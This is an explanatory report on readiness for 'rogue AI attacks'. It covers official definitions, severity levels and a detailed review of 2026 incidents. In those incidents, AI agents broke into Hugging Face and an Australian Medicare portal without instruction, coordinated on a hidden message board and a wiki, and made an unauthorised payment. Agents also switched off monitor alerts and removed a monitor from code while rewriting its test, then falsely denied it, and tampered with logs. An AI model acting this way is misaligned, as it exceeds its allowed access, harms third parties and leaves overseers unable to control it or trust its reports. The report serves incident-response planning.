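# Readiness for rogue AI attacks: how to judge it, and what governments and developers have prepared

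## What counts as a rogue AI attack

A rogue AI attack is a harmful or unauthorised action that an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes against people or computer systems without a human instructing it to. The subject stopped being purely theoretical in July 2026, when models that the developer OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. If a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a gang has a chatbot write its ransomware, specialists call it misuse. The distinction matters for preparation because, unlike misuse, a rogue AI attack may have no culprit to find, only a company that did not know what its software was doing.

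Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent asked to repair a program reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, sometimes for hours and with nobody watching each step. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and sets its task and limits. The operator may be the company that developed the agent's underlying model or a customer such as a bank. The trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not its developer agrees.

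Organisations that defend computer networks already have a routine for handling security incidents, called incident response. The US reference text comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov (2025), the latest revision describes some functions that help an organisation prevent and prepare for incidents, and others that help it discover, manage, recover from and report them. Put simply, there are five stages. Preparation covers everything done beforehand, such as deciding who takes charge and how to cut a system off. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Response means stopping the harm and keeping the evidence, and recovery means restoring systems from a state known to be clean. Reporting, which runs alongside the other stages, means telling the victims, the authorities and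 sometimes the public.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST itself concluded that the conventional stages of incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. Some of the more than 400 participants at its workshop on the question warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. NIST is considering splitting its guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

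### The American agencies' definition

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The practices came with a new term, "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the term does not indicate how capable the systems are. An executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

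The text reproduced in the National Law Review defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures ...". The operator must have imposed these limits "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".

The most important term is "uninstructed", by which the agencies mean that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. An adversary can direct someone else's agent through prompt injection, for example, by hiding commands in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An adversary can also use a backdoor, a deliberate alteration of the model that makes it misbehave when a particular signal appears. The agencies treat the harmful act as instructed in both cases because a person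 wanted it.

"Significant" is the least precise word in the definition. Neither the National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports a threshold for it, monetary or otherwise. The practices recommend that organisations score incidents by severity, so each operator will probably set its own threshold at first, and operators have obvious reasons to set it high.

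"Explicit or implicit" broadens the definition again, since the operator need not have written the rule down. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives a good example of why this is necessary. A company may let a purchasing agent compare offers but not place an order, even though the agent's account technically permits both. The drawback is that people will have to reconstruct an implicit limit after the event, when the operator and the victim may remember it differently.

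The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An example would be an agent that tries to reach an outside server but is blocked. Eurasia Review compares these terms with those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which separates AI incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The two schemes do not match exactly, because an agent that breaks a limit causes a control incident even if it does no damage.

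The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which American law already defines. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But the agencies also list control incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery without authorisation, making a payment nobody approved, or contacting outsiders on its own. A security team that watches only for intruders could miss all of these.

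### Loss of control

Before the agencies coined their term, researchers and legislators mostly spoke of "loss of control", and they did not agree on its meaning either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, used it for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the last condition, describing regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

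The change makes clear that a system counts even if people could still regain control of it at enormous expense, which the earlier text left in doubt. Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme of emergency planning on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain and remove the system. If it is impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that regaining control would be possible, though costly.

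This definition is much stricter than the agencies'. An agent that breaks into a company but stops as soon as its operator ends the program has caused a control incident, but not a loss of control, because the operator easily regained control. The 2025 report also sorted scenarios partly by whether somebody had designed or instructed the AI to undermine human control, so a loss of control can begin with a malicious person, while a control incident cannot.

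*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes three degrees of loss of control. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, for instance human extinction. The border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage. That figure is the $1 billion loss at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

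The method behind the degrees matters because officials may be tempted to use the figure as a trigger. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the damage. They placed each of the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but used the same dollar estimate for both. They acknowledge that the two need not match in every case. As a result, their chart cannot distinguish a costly event that ends in an hour from a less costly one that nobody can stop, which is the difference that matters most to a responder. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so all 12 scenarios lie above the $1.4 billion line and none falls in the Deviation category, where everyday failures belong.

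Other definitions set a much lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues test this definition on a real case, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. The case counts as a loss of control under the EU wording but not under the 2025 Safety Report, because taking back control was simple. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a threshold at least as low as the EU code's, and includes a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. On a literal reading, this includes even a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the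 term "poorly defined to date".

Stix and colleagues warn against false alarms, or "crying wolf". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a web summary of the same work, adds that governments that treat all degrees of loss of control alike will prepare too little for a real crisis, and it recommends different legal duties for each degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more basic objection that most of this literature never defines control itself. It argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. This matters for planning because many malfunctioning agents with no common aim could still leave nobody in charge of a power grid.

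### Five cases

The table applies the agencies' test and the EU code to five cases. The verdicts are based on the published wording, and no authority has ruled on them. None of the five cases, as described, would be a loss of control as the 2026 Safety Report defines it, because in each one somebody can still stop the system without unacceptable expense or harm.

| Case | Who directed the harmful act? | Control incident (US agencies)? | Loss of control (EU code)? | Who can switch it off? |
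|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal breaks into a company with an AI attack tool | The criminal | No, this is misuse | No, the tool obeys its user | The criminal, or whoever supplies the model or the computers |
| Text on a web page hijacks a company's agent | Whoever planted the text | No, the agencies count it as instructed | Arguably yes, the operator no longer directs it | The operator |
| A thief copies model weights and runs the model | The thief | No, the theft is a cybersecurity incident with the AI as its target | Arguably yes for the developer, no for the thief | The thief, or whoever hosts the thief's computers |
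| An agent breaks into a third party to finish a legitimate task | Nobody | Yes | Yes | The operator |
| An agent deletes data by mistake | Nobody | Only if the deletion is significant and breaks a limit, written or implied | Probably yes | The operator |

Under the definitions, a criminal's use of an AI attack tool is clearly not a rogue AI attack, because a person chose the victim and bears the responsibility, however much of the work the AI does. Such cases are common. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that attackers already use AI to automate each stage of an intrusion.

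Critics single out the exclusion of hijacked agents, which TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts as a blind spot. Its writer co-founded a company that sells security services, so he is not a neutral party, but the practical point holds. A company whose agent has just emptied a customer database needs to stop it before finding out from the logs whether the agent misread its task or obeyed a stranger's hidden command. It therefore makes sense to leave the question of whether the action was "uninstructed" to the investigation, and never to make the answer a condition for shutting the agent down. The agencies' distinction is useful afterwards because the remedies differ. Hijacking calls for filtering what the agent reads and looking for the adversary, while uninstructed action calls for changing the agent, its task or its limits.

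A thief who runs a stolen model and sets its tasks is its operator. If the model then exceeded the thief's instructions and attacked someone on its own, the attack would fit the wording of the definition, with the thief in the role of the organisation whose policies the agent broke. No one would expect the thief to report it. The developer knows the model best and bears responsibility for the security failure, but cannot shut the model down.

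Whether an erroneous deletion counts depends on what the operator had allowed. The coding system that wiped the database acted against an explicit instruction, so it meets the test if the loss was significant. An agent told to clear out old files that picks the wrong folder has arguably broken no limit and only done its job badly. Most operators would say they had implied "but not those files", though, and the word "implicit" in the test allows that reading.

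A break-in at a third party is the central case, but even some of these are hard to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that Claude had attacked outside organisations during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, and Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the model took the real organisations for part of the test. Anthropic had told Claude to attack, but not to attack those organisations. The agencies' own examples include an agent that exploits a weakness "introduced by human error", which suggests that an event can still count when the operator made a mistake. But an agent that follows its instructions in a place its operator wrongly thought was sealed differs from one that departs from its mandate.

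Someone can still be legally responsible for an "uninstructed" attack. The agencies state that their practices are voluntary and are not legal guidance. The National Law Review nevertheless predicts that courts will use the practices to judge whether an operator acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. An operator that calls an event a control incident concedes that its own limits failed.

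The power to switch off an agent is more divided than the last column of the table suggests. The operator can end the agent's program and the victim cannot, but the victim controls the accounts and access tokens the agent used to get in, and those may keep working after the program stops. TechRadar's contributor points out that the agencies ask the operator to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control". The victim has to revoke the rest, which it can do only once someone has told it about the attack.

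### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists quickly adopted the word "rogue", which can shift blame from a company to its model. The headline of CNN's *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that "went rogue", but the article is largely about how the company set up the test. It reports that developers often remove a model's safety restrictions for such tests, and that this test environment was not completely cut off from outside networks. Read that way, the story is about a company that left its test environment insecure.

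Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many in his field would see Anthropic's mistakes as "sloppy", and that an ordinary security firm that made them could face lawsuits and perhaps regulators. Eurasia Review objects to the phrase "AI gone rogue" itself because it covers three different failures: a criminal using a tool, an agent that exceeds its task, and a model that gives a wrong answer.

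One argument for still keeping the word is that an attack is harder to detect when no human intends it, because nobody at the operator has a reason to look. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations as early as April, but the company found out only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," and added that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is.

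Deterrence also works differently on AI agents. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Gold that models weigh the consequences of their actions only if their training has taught them to. The prospect of arrest would stop most people from robbing a vault if they needed $10 million by the evening, but an agent faces no such prospect. Gruetzemacher thinks strong defences might deter a future AI that plans a takeover, by making success less certain, but nobody has yet had to face such a system. For now, deterrence works on companies, which supports Martin's side of the argument.

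A rogue AI attack is easier to respond to than a criminal one when the AI's operator meant no harm, because the operator can stop the agent, hand over its records and warn other victims, which a criminal gang will not do. In TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, the head of Hugging Face says he strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

All this could also be said of an industrial accident such as a chlorine leak, which nobody calls rogue. The comparison is fair as far as blame is concerned, but it is weaker on response, because an agent still working on its task may look for a way around attempts to stop it, while chlorine does not look for a way around a closed valve. The word "rogue" therefore seems defensible in a narrow sense, to mean that no human gave the instruction. Used this way, it doesn't describe what the machine "wanted"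 or excuse anyone who built or ran it.

### Four levels of severity

Several scales of severity already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has warning levels from 0 to 5. Gruetzemacher has three classes, ranked by how drastic a government's measures would have to be, up to shutting down the power supply. Apollo's degrees, described above, are based on economic damage. Nobody knows the damage in the first hours of an incident, but a responder may be able to establish where the system is running and whether its operator can still stop it. Those two facts determine who has to act.

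The four levels below are based on that question. They are a planning aid and have no official standing. A higher level does not necessarily mean more harm, since an agent at level 1 that wipes a hospital's records may do more damage than a stray copy at level 3. An attack also does not have to pass through the levels in order.

1. **An agent breaks its limits inside its operator's systems.** The wiped database belongs here. The operator holds the logs, the off switch and usually the bill, and outsiders may never hear of it.
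2. **An agent acts against outsiders, but the operator can still switch it off.** This was the position at Hugging Face in July 2026. The victim sees the attack and cannot end it at its source, while the operator could end it and may not know that it is happening.
3. **Copies run on computers that the operator does not control.** Ending the original program no longer ends the attack. Stopping it takes the owners of those computers, the companies that host them and possibly a court. A stolen model that has slipped from the thief's hands would also count.
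4. **Many copies sustain themselves and disrupt essential services.** Here the 2026 Safety Report's definition plainly applies, as it may already at level 3 if the copies are hard enough to find. Every way of stopping them that remains, such as shutting down networks or data centres, does serious harm of its own to the people it is supposed to protect.

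## What the incidents of 2026 showed

None of the rogue AI attacks that came to light in 2026 went beyond level 2. In each one, the operator could have ended the agent's program if it had known there was a reason to. The cases are therefore mostly evidence about delay. Part of the delay is the detection lag, the time between an agent's harmful action and when someone able to respond learns of it. The rest is the time between when the operator learns what its agent did and when it tells the people affected. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag but doesn't make a company disclose what it knows, so the table lists the two separately.

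| Case | Action began | Operator knew | Others learned of it | Days before the operator knew | Days the operator knew before others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the break-in itself and published it on 16 July; OpenAI told it who was responsible on 20 July and the public on 21 July | 9 | 0 |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Government on 10 September, public on 24 September | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
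| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Late July | Public on 30 July | About three months | A few days |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | By 19 June | Weeks before September | Public on 4 September, from outside researchers | Unclear | Weeks |
| OpenAI agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | 26 June | September | Public in mid-October | 67 to 96 | 12 to 45 |
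| OpenAI agent switches off a monitor's alerts | 3 October | 3 October | Public on 20 October | 0 | 17 |
| OpenAI agent removes a monitor from copied code | 6 October | 6 October | Public on 20 October | 0 | 14 |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, measured in one time zone. Counting from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

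The table has no column for when someone stopped the action, because often nobody did. Reviews of old test records uncovered the Medicare and Anthropic cases long after the agents had finished.

### Cases that the victim noticed first

Hugging Face found intruders in its systems several days before OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system uses a language model to separate security alerts from everyday noise. In the week of 13 July, this system connected several signals and flagged the break-in, after the intruders had spent a weekend moving through internal systems. Among other fixes, the company then made sure that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alerts that weekend did not reach staff that quickly.

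The company fixed the weakness, removed the intruders, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. It told the public on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose model it was.

Hugging Face's staff used AI models to reconstruct what happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because the providers' safety filters could not tell a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on their own computers. Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which covers 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This is longer than the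 period OpenAI gives for the break-in, 11 to 13 July, presumably because the timeline includes the agents' first approaches.

Luck played a large part in OpenAI's discovery of its own role in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd account activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing in the alert linked the activity to Hugging Face. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files those agents had stored with another company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

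Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them as part of its own clean-up. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Hugging Face could supply the evidence linking the attack to OpenAI only because it had kept good enough logs.

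OpenAI's staff had seen the agents misbehave well before that. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded an internal server, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

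OpenAI took 55, 23 or 15 days from these three dates to recognise what it was dealing with, compared with the nine days in the table. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The July alert is the most instructive of the three because the responders did much of what a security team should do after a break-in by finding the weakness and closing it. But the agents still had the same task and the same reasons to look for a way out, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. A human intruder who is blocked may give up or go elsewhere, but an agent that still has to finish its test will look for another weakness. Closing the first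 one therefore gains very little time unless the task or the agent also changes.

OpenAI announced that its monitoring would now cover an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at Harvard, told Scientific American that this should have been standard already. OpenAI argues in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but had not applied them to the systems where its least predictable models ran.

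OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find every running version of the models involved, even though it owned all the computers and had strong reason to hurry. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 stores they had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the main model. On 29 July it found one more version still running.

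Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other used an unauthorised shared message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how ExploitGym's scoring program worked.

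The investigation covered only part of the period that matters for judging OpenAI's response. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, while their published report gives its range as 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the warning of 26 May and end six days before the alert of 19 July. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of what its staff saw and decided. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to check that account. Hugging Face's account independently confirms only the events that involved contact between the two companies.

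Investigators also need to check the agents' records. Greenblatt writes that agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. METR says future investigators will need more access than this team had. According to The Decoder, METR asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. METR also suggests starting with narrower inquiries, which could establish the basic facts sooner.

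In the German case, too, the victim acted before the operator said anything. DSEwiki was a website for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, which OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. By 19 June the site's administrator was already deleting them page by page in alphabetical order. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, one agent noticed and put a backup on a page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

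The administrator could only clean up after the agents. OpenAI did not acknowledge the episode until 5 September, the day after the researchers published. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. At least 77 days passed between the first post and the public account of who had written the posts.

### Cases that nobody noticed at the time

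The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian parliament obtained almost 100 pages of the government's emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* presents them in chronological order. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public data, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, did not notice the breach.

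After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of billions of past agent runs, and its security team had found the episode by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. It sent the message to an address where the public can report security weaknesses, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed because OpenAI had not looked, and at least 29 because it had not told anyone. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as attributing the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney much the same reason on 6 October. He also apologised and said the company had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information, according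 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

In the Hugging Face case, staff established the main fact within a day by contacting the victim and comparing records, which suggests that OpenAI was wrong here to check before raising the alarm. Checking first does have a benefit, since a false warning wastes the victim's time and may frighten the public. But an operator that spends a month on its own half of the evidence also leaves the victim with a weakness that others could exploit.

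The government added delays of its own. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the country's signals intelligence agency at 5.26 pm and took the site offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A minister's adviser had asked that day whether anyone had involved the institute. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia said no, explaining that the initial work had focused on handling the breach as an ordinary cyber incident.

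A day earlier, that official had written that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. A news report about OpenAI's new timetable for disclosing incidents had prompted the worry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken far too long to report it. That criticism was fair, but the public wasn't told during the last two weeks partly because his government chose to wait.

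Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which is perhaps the year's most important admission for network defenders. The agent had left traces that Services Australia could check once it knew where to look, but they had not prompted anyone to look.

The Anthropic break-ins that Gallagher and colleagues reported followed the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI went public on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, so Anthropic took at most nine days to find break-ins that had been in its own records for about three months. An Anthropic model also reportedly sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and no one noticed for 72 days.

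In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's case began a month earlier. Google's case and a similar one at Meta arose at Irregular, a firm that tests models for their developers. This arrangement puts another company between the victim and the people who know the model, so the contract has to specify who monitors the logs and who notifies the victim.

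In September, OpenAI announced six more incidents found by its review, along with a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed another four in mid-October. All four had happened in June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a government website refused a model's request for data, but the model got past the refusal and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds.

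Both models had written down doubts about whether their actions were permitted or ethical, and OpenAI had this text in its logs. Finding these cases therefore did not require catching a model that was hiding what it did. An automated grader, another AI model that scores the work, had also examined the hospital-bed task. It marked some of the answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them.

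The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that automated graders rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. A model rewarded for misconduct that nobody notices becomes more likely to repeat it. If he is right, a developer that leaves its logs unread for a long time can help to cause the next incident.

Reviewing all the records is expensive, though a large developer can afford it. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, using about 7,000 specialised processors to work through some 50 petabytes of data. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A bank or hospital that runs agents will have far less to review, but it may not keep the records.

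### Cases that the operator caught the same day

OpenAI was much quicker to detect the two incidents that it disclosed on 20 October. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the company detected both on the day they happened. The incidents were also unusual because the agents interfered with systems that OpenAI had built to catch misconduct.

On 3 October a researcher had an agent turn employees' feedback into test tasks and, to prevent a leak, told it not to send messages. The agent passed work to a subordinate agent, and together they decided that the ban also covered the monitoring system's warnings. The subordinate agent switched the warnings off. The monitor kept running and recording its findings, but the researcher no longer received them.

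On 6 October another agent, which had been warned not to disable monitoring even temporarily, was moving a function from one program to another. A subordinate agent removed the monitor from the new code and rewrote the test that checked for it, so that the test now confirmed the monitor was absent. When asked, the main agent said it had not removed any monitor in operation. OpenAI says this was false.

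OpenAI's automatic stop applied to incidents in the highest severity class. Neither case reached that class, so both agents carried on until people intervened. The company has since extended the stop to actions that disable monitoring. It has also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. OpenAI could not say whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring, and said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation". Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI listed no outsiders as affected.

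Detection took months for the June incidents and hours for the October ones. Some of that difference is probably real improvement, because by mid-October OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring to all evaluations and to all training by trial and reward. But the comparison favours the later cases. A list published in October cannot include an October incident that takes three months to find, so the recent part of any such list contains only quick discoveries. The June cases also took place in research systems that nobody was watching closely, while the October agents were working for particular employees who were waiting for the results.

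### How much harm the agents did

At Hugging Face the agents ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials, read limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and data sets. In Australia the agent saw combined health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In both cases the damage was largely the clean-up. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and the Australian government decided to move the Medicare statistics to a newer website.

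None of this comes near the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for a bounded loss of control. However, the low damage at Hugging Face is weak evidence that its defences worked, because the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They could have deleted or altered a great deal but had no reason to. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent with a different task might have had a reason to cause damage.

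The Australian accounts also differ on how far the agents went. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agents' contacts with three other government sites had turned out to be "entirely normal". The documents that parliament later obtained describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before the agent turned to the Medicare site. That attempt would probably count as a near-miss under the American agencies' definitions, and a government that records it as normal traffic loses the warning it provides.

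Some of the most direct damage happened outside tests. In July, users of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, reported that it had deleted their files and whole working databases without their consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes this as an incident with realised harm to users and businesses, though an AI system wrote the assessment. The users lost their data at once and noticed with almost no delay. The useful preparation was a recent backup that the agent could not reach.

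### How common such incidents are

The published totals count different things, so adding them together would be misleading. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October, the earliest from January. By 6 October the company had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. That number is higher because one incident can affect many organisations and not every notice leads to a public entry. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI risk, METR had catalogued 44 cases up to May 2026 in which agents inside AI companies knowingly overstepped their instructions. In one case, an OpenAI model tried to hack METR's own systems.

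All these totals leave out undiscovered incidents, and judging by the table, there are probably many. The Medicare breach, the wallet payment and Anthropic's break-ins became known only because two developers searched their archives after a scandal. A company that has not searched has nothing to report, so outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company whose agents did nothing wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents live internet access in 122 test runs. In 10 of them (about 8%), agents took actions that the institute had not permitted, 19 in total. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the institute told the agents to break into three simulated networks, named the systems they could attack and several that were off limits, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It allowed internet access so that the agents could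 download tools, as a human attacker would.

The 8% figure therefore applies to agents that were ordered to attack and had fewer safeguards than a paying customer's agent would have, not to an agent that books travel. The Hugging Face attack took place under similar conditions, without the usual filters, and involved an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. But the deleted databases and the October cases show that agents doing ordinary work also exceed their limits, and nobody has published a comparable rate for such agents.

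OpenAI appears in six of the table's seven rows, partly because it has looked for incidents and published them more than others have. In the British tests, only two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. These figures are not enough to rank the companies either, because we don't know how many runs each company's models had. For a regulator or customer comparing suppliers, a long list of disclosed incidents is weak evidence that a product is dangerous and better evidence that the company reads its logs.

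## Which scenarios to prepare for

Judging readiness requires specifying the attack first. Good backups, for example, can help a hospital recover quickly from an agent that deletes its records, but they don't help if the agent publishes the records. Planners can draw on the incidents of 2026 for levels 1 and 2, but for levels 3 and 4 they have to rely on tests of what AI models can do.

Those tests mostly measure ability. Testers tell a model to attack something and record how far it gets. A rogue AI attack also requires the model to attack without being asked, and a high score doesn't show how often that would happen.

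### Level 1: an agent breaks its limits inside its operator's systems

An agent needs almost no special skill for this. Its operator has already given it an account, tools and permission to work, so one misread instruction can be enough, as happened to the users whose databases disappeared in July. Test results also support this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

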